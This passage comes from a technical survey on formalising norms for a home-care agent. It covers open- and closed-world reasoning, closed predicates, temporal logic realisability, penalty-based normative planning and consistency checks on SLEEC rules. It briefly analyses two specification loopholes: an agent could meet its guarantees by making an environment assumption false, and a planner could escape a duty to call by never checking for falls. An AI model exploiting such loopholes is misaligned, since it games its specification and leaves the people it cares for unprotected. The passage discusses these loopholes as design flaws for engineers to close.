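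The inference is valid, and similar ones are often useful. For example, a medical ontology can infer from a record of a fracture that some bone is broken, even if nobody noted which one. The problem here is that the axioms assume the agent kept its norms. The engineer introduced the class Prohibited to avoid that assumption, but the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited brings it back for every obligatory action.

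With the exception for emergency calls added to the consent norm, the reasoner can infer only that every fall response either has a user's consent or is an emergency call, meaning one that reaches only emergency support. It can't tell which applies to call8, because the log might omit a recipient. A useful precaution is to have the auditing software list every action for which the ontology entails a consent but doesn't identify who gave it.

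### Two names for one person

OWL also doesn't make the unique name assumption, used in some description logics, that different names always refer to different individuals. A reasoner given a faulty log may therefore infer that the names of two different people refer to the same person.

Suppose the builders allow each contact at most one approver, and a software fault makes the log list both Maria and Anna as approvers of text5. The reasoner infers that "maria" and "anna" are two names for the same woman, rather than reporting the error an engineer would expect, because the ontology has models and the two names refer to the same woman in all of them. Whatever is true of one is then true of the other. Unless the ontology states that no user is an outsider, Maria becomes an outsider, so the consent norm applies to messages sent to her, and Anna becomes a user, so every message she approved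 has a user's consent.

The remedy is to state that Maria and Anna are different individuals. The ontology then becomes inconsistent, and the engineer can find the fault. In OWL, a single axiom can state that all the names in a list refer to different individuals.

Norms that limit a number also need a statement that different names refer to different individuals. Suppose the agent must not send a message to more than two outsiders, and the log lists four outsiders as recipients of one message. Without that statement, the reasoner can't conclude that the agent broke the norm, because the four names might refer to only two people. If the log lists just one recipient, the reasoner can't conclude that the agent kept the norm, even with the statement, because other recipients may be missing.

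OWL does not assume that different names refer to different people, which is useful because an address book can list the same person twice, for instance under a mobile number and a landline. Duplicates become likely if the builders merge the agent's address book with a clinic's, and a reasoner that assumed unique names would count one person as two.

### Ways to close the record

*Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) treats the long debate over the open-world and closed-world assumptions as settled by a 1977 workshop paper, which showed how to answer closed-world questions by open-world reasoning. On this view, an engineer need only pick an assumption and convert the questions carefully.

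The simplest conversion method is to add the negation of every statement that the ontology doesn't entail, but the consent norm can make this produce a contradiction. For text2, the ontology entails neither that the text is prohibited nor that a user consented to it. The norm requires one of these to be true, so adding both negations contradicts it. This can't happen with Horn rules, which have no "or" in their conclusions. That is one reason given in the 2024 paper for preferring them to description logic.

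An engineer who stays with description logic has to choose which parts of the ontology to close. Consent records are a natural candidate, but the class Prohibited isn't, because the reasoner is supposed to infer its members.

One way to close them is to write closure axioms, ordinary statements that nothing is missing. For example, text2 : ¬∃consentedBy.User states that no user consented to text2, and text2 : ∀target.{anna} states that Anna was its only recipient. Any OWL 2 DL reasoner accepts these statements, but somebody has to generate them for every action in the log and update them when the log changes. If Maria's consent to text2 arrives a day late, adding it makes the ontology inconsistent until somebody deletes the first axiom.

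Logic programs avoid this maintenance with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. As a rule, the consent norm would look like this:

```
consented(X)  :- consentedBy(X,Z), user(Z).
prohibited(X) :- contact(X), target(X,Y),
                 outsider(Y), not consented(X).
```

The program classifies text2 as prohibited while there is no consent entry, and withdraws the conclusion when one arrives. Such rules are difficult to combine with an open-world ontology. *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics* (Gogacz, Murlak and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that these combinations have higher complexity or are even undecidable.

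A third approach keeps the ontology as it is and declares some of its classes and relations to be closed predicates. The reasoner then considers only models in which each closed predicate has exactly the members listed in the data. If consentedBy is closed and the log contains no consent for text2, then nobody consented to text2 in any of these models, so the ontology entails a violation. For call8, the axioms require a consent that the closed relation doesn't contain, so no model remains and the reasoner reports an inconsistency where it previously inferred a consent.

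Closing the wrong predicate can make the data inconsistent with the ontology. Suppose the data lists Anna only as a daughter, and the ontology includes the axiom that every daughter is an outsider. If the engineer closes Outsider, the ontology requires Anna to be in the class but the closed list excludes her, so there is no model. A class is safe to close only if the data already lists every member the ontology implies.

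If every class and relation in an axiom is closed, the axiom becomes an integrity constraint, which is a test that the data either passes or fails. Consider the most direct version of the consent norm:

Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊑ ∃consentedBy.User

As an ordinary axiom, this makes the reasoner assume that a consent exists for every contact with an outsider. With all five predicates closed, it requires the log to contain a consent for each contact, and text2 fails the test. Lutz and colleagues note that once the data passes, such an axiom has no further effect on query answers. This validation is easy to run because it amounts to a database query, but it tests only the log, so a failure may mean that the agent broke the norm or that nobody logged the consent.

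### Why closed predicates make queries harder

In the smaller logics, closing a list can make reasoning harder, even though it rules out models. In data complexity, DL-Lite queries are normally in AC⁰, a very low class, and EL queries are in PTIME, but certain queries become coNP-hard in both logics once an engineer closes some predicates.

The cause is a hidden "or". Suppose that Maria and Jan share the home, and that the ontology states two things about approval:

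- FallResponse ⊑ ∃consentedBy.⊤ (every fall response has an approver)
- ∃consentedBy⁻.⊤ ⊑ User (every approver is a user, where consentedBy⁻ is the relation read backwards)

The log contains a fall response without a named approver. Maria has a pacemaker and Jan has a hearing aid. If User is closed and lists only these two, one of them must have approved the call. The ontology then entails that the approver has a pacemaker or a hearing aid, but not which. If User is open, the approver might be a third person, so even the "or" statement doesn't follow.

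Each such call now has two possible approvers, Maria and Jan. Suppose the log groups calls into reports, each with two calls in a "day" column and two in a "night" column. An auditor asks whether any report has both day calls approved by Jan and both night calls approved by Maria. The answer is a certain "yes" only if every possible assignment of approvers to calls produces at least one such report. With 30 calls, there are more than a billion assignments. The proof by Lutz and colleagues has this structure, with each call representing a true-or-false variable and each report a clause of a logical formula. The question therefore has a certain "yes" exactly when the formula can't be satisfied.

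EL has a second source of hidden choices, which arises when a relation is closed. Suppose that every fall response needs at least one approver who is legally competent to consent:

FallResponse ⊑ ∃consentedBy.Competent

The log lists Maria and Jan as the only approvers of a call, and consentedBy is closed. One of them must be competent, but the reasoner can't determine which. DL-Lite can't express this requirement in the same way. Its closest version would state that everyone who approves anything is competent, so the reasoner would conclude that both Maria and Jan are competent.

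For expressive logics, closing predicates doesn't make query answering harder in the worst case. Queries over ALC are already coNP-complete in data complexity without closed predicates, and Lutz and colleagues prove that they stay in coNP even with inverse relations, subrelations and closed predicates.

### Which queries stay easy

In the lighter logics, DL-Lite and EL, an ontology with a given set of closed predicates is either easy or hard to query. In DL-Lite, either a reasoner can rewrite all queries as database queries or at least one query is coNP-complete. In EL, either a reasoner can answer all queries in polynomial time or at least one query is coNP-complete. In both logics, a program can work out in polynomial time which case applies.

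The easy cases are of limited help because closing predicates has no benefit in them. Lutz and colleagues show that they are exactly the cases in which closing leaves the answers to all queries unchanged, provided that the data is consistent with the ontology. So if closing a list adds even one answer to a query, some query about that ontology is hard.

But an auditor usually has one particular question, which may be easy to answer even if other questions about the same ontology are hard. If relations such as consentedBy may be closed, and PTIME does not equal NP, it is undecidable whether a given query is tractable, and some queries are neither tractable nor coNP-complete. If only classes may be closed, Lutz and colleagues tie the classification of queries to a family of constraint problems that had not yet been classified when they wrote.

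One useful group of queries always stays easy to answer. The ontology must be in DL-Lite, and the query must be quantifier-free, meaning that every individual it mentions is part of the answer. "List each text together with its recipient, where the recipient is an outsider" qualifies, but "List each text that some user approved" doesn't, because the approver isn't part of the answer. Also, no axiom may place an open relation inside a closed one. For instance, an engineer who closes consentedBy can't have an open relation approvedByPhone and state that every approval by phone is a consent. Without this last condition, even checking whether the log is consistent with the ontology can be NP-complete. SPARQL, a common query language for web data, is close to this group, so the restriction on queries may exclude few queries in practice. In EL the restriction doesn't help, since an engineer can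 move the complicated part of the query into the ontology and give it a class name.

Closing predicates also allows more expressive questions. An auditor can ask anything that ordinary SQL can express about the closed part of the data, including "not", and combine it with a query about the open part. If the open query and the consistency check were easy before, the combination is easy too. This is enough to audit the consent norm. Suppose the ontology states that daughters and neighbours are outsiders, and that the engineer closes Contact, User, target and consentedBy. The auditor can then ask for every text and recipient where:

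- the ontology entails that the recipient is an outsider, and
- the log contains no user's consent to the text.

The whole question then runs as a database query, so the auditor can use the negation that neither DL-Lite nor EL can express in an axiom. If the consent records are wrong or incomplete, the answers may be wrong too.

### Softer ways to close a list

If a closed predicate is missing even one entry that the ontology requires, the result is a contradiction. Circumscription allows such gaps. The engineer selects classes to minimise, and the reasoner considers only models in which those classes have no unnecessary members. *Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases* (Lutz, Manière and Nolte, 2023) gives the example of a database that lists Greenpeace and WWF as non-profit corporations. Neither is rich, but the ontology requires a rich non-profit to exist. This is a contradiction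 if the list is closed. Under circumscription, the reasoner concludes that the list is incomplete but still treats it as nearly complete.

In a description logic, minimising a relation makes reasoning undecidable, so the engineer can't minimise consentedBy itself. A workaround is to define a class of contacts that have consent and minimise that:

UserConsented ≡ ∃consentedBy.User

Nothing requires text2 to be in this class, so the reasoner leaves it out and concludes that the text is prohibited. The axioms do require call8 to be in the class, because it is a fall response, so circumscription infers a consent for it, just as open-world reasoning does. Circumscription's tolerance of missing entries is useful when the list is incomplete, but here it hides the conflict that a closed predicate would expose.

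Circumscription also makes reasoning computationally harder. For ALC with common extensions, the data complexity of queries rises from coNP to Π₂ᵖ, a class most researchers believe is harder. The reasoner must consider every candidate model in which the answer fails and, for each one, search for a smaller model that rules it out. In EL, even checking whether one named action belongs to one class becomes Π₂ᵖ-complete. In DL-Lite, this check can still be done in polynomial time, and more complex queries are coNP-complete.

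Another option is to state that a class is finite without listing its members. Gogacz and colleagues call a model partially finite if a chosen class has finitely many members, while the rest of the model may be infinite. This is weaker than closing the class, because the models can include members that the data doesn't list.

Some norms conflict only if a class is finite. Suppose the home-care agent works in shifts, where every shift has a later shift and the relation "later" is transitive. The agent must call an outsider in each shift and, to spread the burden, never call the same outsider in two shifts. Under the open-world assumption these norms are consistent, since a model may contain infinitely many outsiders, with a new one for every shift. If the class of outsiders is finite, the agent eventually has to call somebody again, so the norms can't all hold. The engineer can find this conflict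 without knowing who the outsiders are or how many there are.

Reasoning about partially finite models is harder to organise than ordinary reasoning. In many description logics, one infinite model is enough to refute every query of the usual kind that doesn't follow. Gogacz and colleagues show that there may be no single partially finite model that does this. In a home-care version of their example, day and night shifts alternate forever, and each shift has a contact person from a finite staff. A model with two people who alternate shows that consecutive shifts need not share a contact. But in that model, every shift has the same contact as the shift two places later. Refuting that pattern requires a different model, such as one with three people in rotation, and no single finite staff refutes every such query.

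Despite this, query answering stays 2EXPTIME-complete in ALC with transitive relations, the logic that Gogacz and colleagues study. They also use the method to compare two queries before any data exists. An engineer could check whether a "yes" to one audit question guarantees a "yes" to another for every log with a complete list of users. If it does, the second question is redundant whenever the answer to the first is "yes". The results are theoretical, and home-care companies cannot yet buy a tool based on them.

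The remedies differ most clearly in how they treat the two problem cases, the text and the fall response that have no consent entry. The table uses the consent norm without its exception for emergency calls.

| Remedy | text2 | call8 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (open world) | Undetermined | Infers a consent | Few firm verdicts |
| Closure axioms | Violation | Inconsistent | Statements for every logged action, which somebody must update |
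| Negation as failure | Violation | Conflict between norms | Hard to combine with an open-world ontology |
| Closed predicates | Violation | Inconsistent | Some queries become coNP-hard in DL-Lite and EL |
| Circumscription | Violation | Infers a consent | Higher complexity, and only classes can be minimised |
| Validation | Reports a missing consent | Reports a missing consent | Tests the record and derives nothing new |

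### When is a log complete enough to close?

Closing a log means treating any event it doesn't record as not having happened, which is sound only if the log is complete. Suppose Maria says "yes, text her" in the kitchen and the microphone misses it. If the consent record is closed, the reasoner will wrongly classify the permitted text message as a violation. Under the open-world assumption, it would leave the verdict undetermined, and somebody could ask Maria.

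A serious weakness of the open-world assumption is that it rewards poor record-keeping. If an agent never logs whether anyone consented, a reasoner can't conclude that any text it sends violates the consent norm. If the reasoner instead treats the consent records as complete, the agent's builders must make it log each consent to pass an audit. That seems the better default for a norm meant to protect Maria, as long as people treat a violation found this way as a reason to investigate.

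Closing the list of contacts can hide a violation, whereas closing the list of consents can make a harmless text look like one. To certify that the agent sent no prohibited texts, an auditor has to assume that the log contains every text. If the agent's software failed to log a prohibited text, the certificate is wrong.

It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each class and relation whether to treat its data as complete. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter mention map data such as OpenStreetMap, where the geographical data may be complete while people's annotations are not. In the home-care system, the phone company's records might justify treating the list of calls as complete. Spoken consent is much harder to capture, and the list of outsiders can't be complete if strangers can ring the agent.

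An auditor who isn't sure the consent records are complete can run the check twice, once under the open-world assumption and once with the records treated as complete. If the data is consistent with the closed reading, closing predicates can only add answers, so every violation found under the open-world assumption remains. If a text becomes a violation only after closing, that verdict depends on the records being complete, and Maria may still remember whether she agreed to the text.

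## How are deadlines, order and the effects of actions specified?

Suppose the home-care agent has four minutes after a fall to call emergency support. An engineer can express part of this norm in an OWL 2 ontology by defining a class of late calls, those with a recorded delay of more than four minutes. But OWL 2 can compare numbers only with fixed values. It can't subtract the time of the fall from the time of the call, so another program has to calculate and enter each delay. The class also leaves out the worst violation, which is never making the call, because there is then no delay to record.

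A description logic interpretation also represents a single situation, with no before or after. If Maria consents at noon and withdraws her consent at one o'clock, an ontology that records both facts without times is inconsistent. The engineer could treat moments as individuals and link them with a relation such as *later*, but would then have to write axioms for the order of time, which temporal logics have built in.

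### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a trace as a sequence of moments. At each moment, basic statements such as "fall" and "call" are either true or false. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) lists the usual operators:

| Operator | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next moment |
| p U q (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that |
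| F p (finally) | p is true now or later |
| G p (globally) | p is true now and at every later moment |
| ONCE p | p is true now or was true earlier |
| H p (historically) | p is true now and was true at every earlier moment |

Without its deadline, the fall norm is G(fall → F call), meaning that a call follows every fall. An agent that puts off the call forever breaks this norm, but no log can ever prove it, since the call might still come. To add the deadline, let each moment last one minute:

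G(fall → (call ∨ X call ∨ XX call ∨ XXX call ∨ XXXX call))

Any violation now shows up at a definite moment, four minutes after the fall, so logicians call this a safety property. If each moment lasted one second, the formula would need 241 alternatives. Metric temporal logics avoid this by attaching the time limit to the operator, as in G(fall → F≤4 call). SLEEC rules also have built-in time windows.

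LTL formulas are normally evaluated on infinite traces, but logs are finite. On a finite trace, "F≤4 call" (a call within four minutes) is false if the trace stops before a call. If Maria falls one minute before the log ends and the agent has not yet called, the formula counts as violated, although the agent had three minutes left. The same problem arises after every fall when a program monitors the agent as it runs, so the program needs a third verdict, besides true and false, for duties that are unfulfilled but not yet overdue.

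The consent norm needs an operator that refers to the past. G(contact → ONCE consent) allows a contact only if Maria has consented at some time, so one "yes" in March covers every text in October. A stricter version might require consent within the past day. The English norm doesn't specify how long consent lasts, so the engineer has to ask.

### Rules that no agent can keep

A set of temporal formulas is satisfiable if at least one trace makes them all true. Satisfiability is too weak a test for an agent, because the agent doesn't control everything in the trace. The home-care agent decides whether to call, but has no control over whether Maria falls or consents. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) defines a stronger property, realisability. A specification is realisable if some finite-state machine can read the inputs and produce outputs so that the specification holds in every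 possible execution.

These two rules are satisfiable but not realisable:

- G(fall → F≤4 call)
- G(call → consent), where "consent" means that Maria agrees at that moment

A day without falls or calls satisfies both rules, but no agent can guarantee that both will hold. In a game where an opponent controls Maria, the opponent can make her fall in minute 0 and refuse help from then on. The agent then breaks the consent rule if it calls in any of minutes 0 to 4, and the fall rule if it doesn't. The builders therefore have to change the rules rather than improve the software.

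A specification can also be unrealisable because it requires knowledge of the future. Suppose the agent must call at the moment of a fall if Maria will still be on the floor two minutes later, and must not call otherwise. There is a right choice in either case, but the agent has to make it before it knows whether she will still be on the floor. If the builders let the agent wait two minutes before deciding, the rule becomes realisable.

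*A Cookbook for Temporal Conceptual Data Modelling with Description Logics* (Artale, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2012) notes that satisfiability for propositional temporal logic with the full set of operators is PSPACE-complete. Realisability is 2EXPTIME-complete. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) outlines the classical method for deciding it, which translates the formula into an automaton that reads the trace and tracks which obligations the agent has yet to meet, then solves a two-player game on the automaton's states. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If the agent can win, its winning strategy is a program that follows all the rules, so the method can generate an agent as well as test its norms.

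GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL that requires less computation than full LTL. A GR(1) specification separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the agent. Both can include conditions on the initial state, conditions that link one moment to the next, and conditions that must be true infinitely often. The fall norm can be written in GR(1) if the agent keeps a counter of the minutes since an unanswered fall. The guarantees are that the counter rises by one each minute until a call resets it, and that it never passes four.

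*A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) credits GR(1) with a polynomial-time algorithm, while *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) reports that it is complete for exponential time. Both are right, because they measure different inputs. The time is polynomial in the number of states of the game, but that number grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no statements, and 30 statements already produce about a billion states. The 2021 paper also proves that realisability for Safety LTL, a fragment that covers every safety property LTL can express, is complete for exponential time. Researchers had expected it to be complete for double exponential time. Norms with deadlines benefit from this result if the deadlines are short enough to write out.

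Assumptions make more specifications realisable, but they need scrutiny. If the builders assume that Maria will consent at some point within four minutes of any fall, the agent can keep both rules by calling when she does, but the proof doesn't cover a home where she refuses. An agent may also be able to satisfy "if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees" by making an assumption false. For example, if the builders assume that the battery is recharged again and again, but the agent decides when to visit the charger, it can satisfy the specification by staying away, without meeting any of the guarantees.

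### Adding time to a description logic

The statements "fall" and "call" don't identify who fell. If Maria and Jan both fall within four minutes, a single call satisfies the LTL formula, even if the agent mentions only Maria. The engineer can write a separate formula for each resident, but this doesn't work for a system whose residents come and go. Temporal description logics combine temporal operators with classes and relations:

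Fallen ⊑ F ∃helpedBy.EmergencySupport

This means that anyone who is in the class Fallen at some moment gets help from emergency support, at that moment or later. Classes and relations can have different members at each moment, but an engineer can declare a name rigid so that its members never change. For example, the relation *hasDaughter* might be rigid, while *helpedBy* isn't.

In ALC, rigid relations together with temporal operators inside classes make reasoning undecidable. A rigid relation can link individuals in an endless chain, which forms a grid with a column for each individual and a row for each moment. Because the chain never changes, moving one column across and then one row up leads to the same cell as moving up and then across. This wouldn't be guaranteed if the relation could change. Axioms can specify which classes may appear in neighbouring cells, which is enough to simulate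 any computer. Each row represents the computer's memory at one step, and the row above represents it at the next. A reasoner that could always decide whether such an ontology has a model could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

*Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) lists three ways to make reasoning decidable again. The first is to drop general axioms, although reasoning time still grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The second is to allow temporal operators only on classes and exclude rigid relations. The third is to apply temporal operators only to whole axioms and facts. This allows G(maria : Fallen → F maria : Helped), but not the general statement that everyone who falls gets help later.

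The table shows how the worst case varies. *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering in the Extended DL-Lite Family* (2020) gives the figures for temporal operators on whole axioms, and Artale and colleagues give the DL-Lite figure.

| Base logic | Where temporal operators may appear | Rigid names | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALC | On whole axioms and facts | None | EXPTIME, the same as without time |
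| ALC | On whole axioms and facts | Classes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | On whole axioms and facts | Classes and relations | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | Inside classes | Relations | Undecidable |
| DL-Lite with "and", "or" and "not" | Inside classes | Classes and relations | PSPACE-complete |

Artale and colleagues distinguish limits that apply at each moment, such as "the agent may talk to at most one outsider at a time", from limits over a lifetime, such as "the agent may tell at most two outsiders, ever, about Maria's diagnosis". Lifetime limits need temporal operators on relations. Artale and colleagues were surprised to find that even DL-Lite becomes undecidable when these are combined with the full set of temporal operators on classes. If the only temporal operators on classes are "always" and "sometime", reasoning is NP-complete.

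Two other extensions are relevant to home care. In *Metric Temporal Extensions of DL-Lite and Interval-Rigid Names* (2018), a name can stay rigid for a set period, which could represent a consent that lasts a day. Reasoning in this DL-Lite setting stays in PSPACE when the axioms apply at all times. *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) covers names that refer to different individuals at different times, such as "the nurse on duty". Adding them to an extension of ALC makes reasoning undecidable over infinite traces. Reasoning is decidable over finite traces in which new individuals may appear, but the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

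### What an action changes

Temporal formulas specify which traces are allowed, but an agent also needs to know what its actions do in order to plan. Action languages describe the direct and indirect effects of actions and the conditions under which each action is possible. For example, the home-care agent can call only if the phone line is free. Software can use these statements to build a diagram with states as nodes and actions as arrows.

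The description must also cover what an action leaves alone. Calling emergency support doesn't unlock the front door or end Maria's consent to other calls, and listing everything that each action doesn't change would take forever. Action languages use a law of inertia instead, under which facts persist unless something changes them. In answer set programming (ASP), it takes one rule:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), time(T+1), not ended(F,T).
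```

A fact continues unless the program can derive that it has ended. This rule, called inertia, is the closed-world reading again, and it makes planning practical. It is a reasonable guess about the state of a door, but it also makes Maria's consent last until the program derives that it has ended. How long consent lasts is a norm, so the specification needs a separate rule for it.

### Plans that may break a norm

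A planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. If it treats norms as hard constraints, it rejects any plan that breaks one. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) instead assign a penalty to each violation. They argue that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a norm that conflicts with an important goal or a more important norm.

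A planning problem in their model consists of the facts that can change, the initial state, and the agent's actions, goals and norms. Each action has preconditions, effects and a duration, and its preconditions must stay true until it ends. Each goal has a value. A norm is a list of five items: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, a deadline, and a cost. The fall norm might be:

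⟨obligation, detectFall, callSupport, 4, 10⟩

The deadline is counted from the end of the triggering action. If the agent starts detectFall at minute 3 and the action takes one minute, the agent must start the call before minute 8. Starting exactly at minute 8 is late. The value of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves, minus the penalties for its violations. Anything that no norm prohibits is permitted.

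An engineer can choose whether an action counts if it starts before the deadline or only if it also ends before then. Requiring the action to end in time suits an obligation to finish something, but it creates a loophole in a prohibition. If the agent must not phone Anna for ten minutes after a fall, a call that starts in minute 9 and ends in minute 12 wouldn't count as a violation.

Shams and colleagues translate the model into ASP and prove that the program's solutions correspond exactly to the valid plans. Their example is an agent that plans for a team after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock costs 5, and failing to stop the water supply within 2 units of detecting poison costs 10. They present three plans:

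- Only the hospital runs, for a value of 25.
- The team achieves both goals but breaks the shelter rule twice, for a value of 33.
- The team achieves both goals and breaks no rule, for a value of 43.

The two better plans depend on a mismatch between the specification and the program. In the specification, the team can build a shelter only if the area has been evacuated and no shock has been detected. But the team can evacuate only after detecting a shock, and no action removes that fact, so it persists by inertia. This makes both the shelter and the camp impossible. The published program omits the condition about shocks, which is why it finds plans with a shelter. The proof of correctness covers the general translation, which this program doesn't follow exactly. Shams and colleagues call the implementation a proof of concept and report no timings.

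Another weakness of the model, for an agent like the home-care one, is that only the agent's own actions trigger norms, and the planner chooses those actions. If the planner leaves out detectFall, the agent never acquires a duty to call, so the planner can avoid the penalty for a violation by not checking for a fall. Shams and colleagues list norms triggered by states of the world as future work.

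*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2018) attaches norms to situations. It distinguishes low-level norms, which specify what an agent must do at a given clock time ("pay tax by 31 January"), from high-level norms, which describe circumstances the agent must recognise for itself ("start sweeping within five minutes of the snow stopping"). Each duty in its logic programs records the agent, the required or prohibited action, the situation, a time constraint and the identity of the rule.

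The time constraint relates the start or end of the action to the start or end of the situation. For the fall norm, the call must start no earlier than the start of the fall and no later than four minutes after it. The lower limit matters because some older systems let an action taken before a duty arose satisfy that duty. In the paper's example, a garage could count last month's repair of a car as the repair it owes now.

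Because each rule has an identity, the program can report which rule an agent broke and on what occasion, such as a teacher's lateness for a particular class. It also checks that the rule was in force at the time. But the program infers a violation when it finds no suitable action, without checking that the deadline has passed. If it ran two minutes after a fall, it could report a missed call while the agent still had two minutes left. Akinkunmi and Babalola illustrate the approach with examples about universities, a tax code and a snow-sweeping robot, but report no experiments. Detecting contradictions between high-level norms would require converting them into low-level ones, and they leave open how to do this.

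### Weighing penalties against time

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) adds penalties to an existing policy language, AOPL. AOPL has strict rules and default rules, and an engineer can state that one default overrides another. Penalties can depend on severity, so that driving 20 mph over the limit incurs three points and a smaller excess incurs fewer. An automatic translator turns the policies into ASP, and the planner reports which rules a plan breaks and the penalty for each violation.

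The agent has two modes. In non-emergency mode it minimises penalties first and uses time only to break ties. In emergency mode it minimises time first, so it would accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save one unit of time. In one traffic example, the emergency plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points, while the non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs none. To protect people, Tummala and Inclezan set a very high penalty for breaking the rules about pedestrians and school buses, and forbid any plan that breaks them.

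They compared their planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose emergency mode looks only for the plan with the fewest steps:

| Test domain | New planner | Earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination (14 scenarios) | Under 0.5 s | 2.3 to 3.4 s |
| Traffic, six possible speeds (10 scenarios) | 3.6 to 5.5 s | 0.6 to 1.8 s |
| Traffic, eleven possible speeds (3 scenarios) | 12.6 to 18.6 s | 0.6 to 1.2 s |

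The new planner is slower in traffic because it also optimises speed. When Tummala and Inclezan made it ignore rules about actions that were physically impossible at the time, its times in traffic fell to between 2.6 and 6 seconds. That might be acceptable before a journey, but it is slow for decisions made while driving.

Its plans are better in some respects. In one emergency scenario, the new planner stops for people crossing the road, whereas the earlier one drives on. But the new planner also approaches the crossing at 85 mph, when the limit is 25 mph. Speeding carries only an ordinary penalty, so the ban on harming people doesn't cover it. The planner avoids harm only where somebody has marked a rule as protecting people.

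An AOPL policy can make an action both obligatory and forbidden without becoming inconsistent, because AOPL distinguishes "not permitted" from "obliged not to". If Maria falls and refuses help, the home-care agent is both obliged to call and not permitted to. The penalties determine what it does, and the result can depend on the length of a time step, because an unmet obligation is penalized at every step, whereas a forbidden call is penalized once. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for failing to call and 3 for calling without consent, and the duty lasts until support knows of the fall. Over five one-minute steps, never calling incurs 10 points, so in non-emergency mode the agent overrides Maria's refusal. If the same five minutes are a single step, never calling incurs 2 points, and the agent respects her refusal.

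An engineer could avoid this by penalizing each missed call only once. The program would then have to track every duty from the fall that triggers it to its deadline. Shams and colleagues' program does this, but Tummala and Inclezan's policies have no deadlines.

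## What do consistency checks find in real rule sets?

Much of the research on checking norms relies on small examples that the researchers invented, but SLEEC rules have had a more realistic test. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for faults in 233 rules for nine systems, including a robot that dresses people and a drone that looks for diseased trees. The people who wrote the rules included a lawyer, an ethicist, a philosopher and a psychologist.

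### How a SLEEC rule works

A SLEEC rule is about events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which are values the agent can read at any time. A fall and a phone call are events. Whether Maria refuses help is a measure. The names of events start with a capital letter and the names of measures with a small one. The home-care agent might have this rule:

```
when FallDetected then CallSupport within 4 minutes
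  unless userRefuses then not CallSupport within 4 minutes
```

The part after "when" is the trigger, which can include conditions on measures, and the part after "then" is the response. The "unless" clause is a defeater, which in this rule replaces the duty to call with a ban on calling. A defeater with no response switches the rule off, so the agent may call or not. A response can have a fallback, as in "CallSupport within 4 minutes otherwise CallNeighbour within 2 minutes".

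The meaning of a rule depends on traces. Each state in a trace records which events occur, the value of every measure, and the time. Let δᵢ be the time of state i, and suppose that a rule triggers in that state:

- The trace fulfils "e within t" if event e occurs in some state j with δᵢ ≤ δⱼ ≤ δᵢ + t.
- It fulfils "not e within t" if e occurs in no such state.
- It fulfils "A otherwise B" if it fulfils A, or if it misses A's deadline and then fulfils B, where the time for B starts at that deadline.

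A trace satisfies a rule if it fulfils the rule's response every time the rule triggers. The behaviour of a rule set, written L(Rules), is the set of traces that satisfy every rule.

These definitions have consequences that a lawyer reading the rules might not expect. In the fall rule, the agent checks for a refusal only at the moment of the fall, so if Maria refuses and changes her mind a minute later, the ban still lasts four minutes. An agent also complies with the rule if it never calls emergency support but always phones the neighbour after missing the deadline. "Otherwise" therefore expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation without counting the original failure as a violation, so an auditor who cares about missed calls has to look for them separately.

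Rules with two exceptions can mean different things in different tools. For example, a rule might require the agent to call emergency support after a fall, unless Maria refuses, in which case it must not call, unless she is bleeding, in which case it must call a doctor. Suppose Maria falls, is bleeding and wants help. Feng and colleagues let the last exception that applies override everything before it, so the agent must call a doctor. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* treats the bleeding clause as an exception to the refusal clause alone, so the agent must call emergency support. A footnote in that paper mentions the other way of grouping the clauses as an alternative.

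The word "unless" is open to interpretation. "The agent calls unless Maria refuses" can suggest that the agent doesn't call if she refuses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* argues that this suggestion isn't part of the meaning, because a speaker can cancel it by adding "and even then it may call". On this reading, "unless" means an inclusive "or". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that this reading makes a chain of exceptions ambiguous, since "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "p or q, and p or r".

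### Five kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a care robot that opens curtains. Two of its rules, r5 and r8, are:

```
r5: when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
      unless underDressed
r8: when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

If a dressed user asks at noon, r5 requires the robot to open the curtains by 12:30, but r8 forbids it from opening them until after 12:40. Rule r5 therefore has a vacuous conflict, meaning that no trace that triggers it satisfies all the rules. A vacuous conflict doesn't make the rules inconsistent, just as an unsatisfiable class doesn't make an ontology inconsistent, because the robot can satisfy both rules if no dressed user ever asks.

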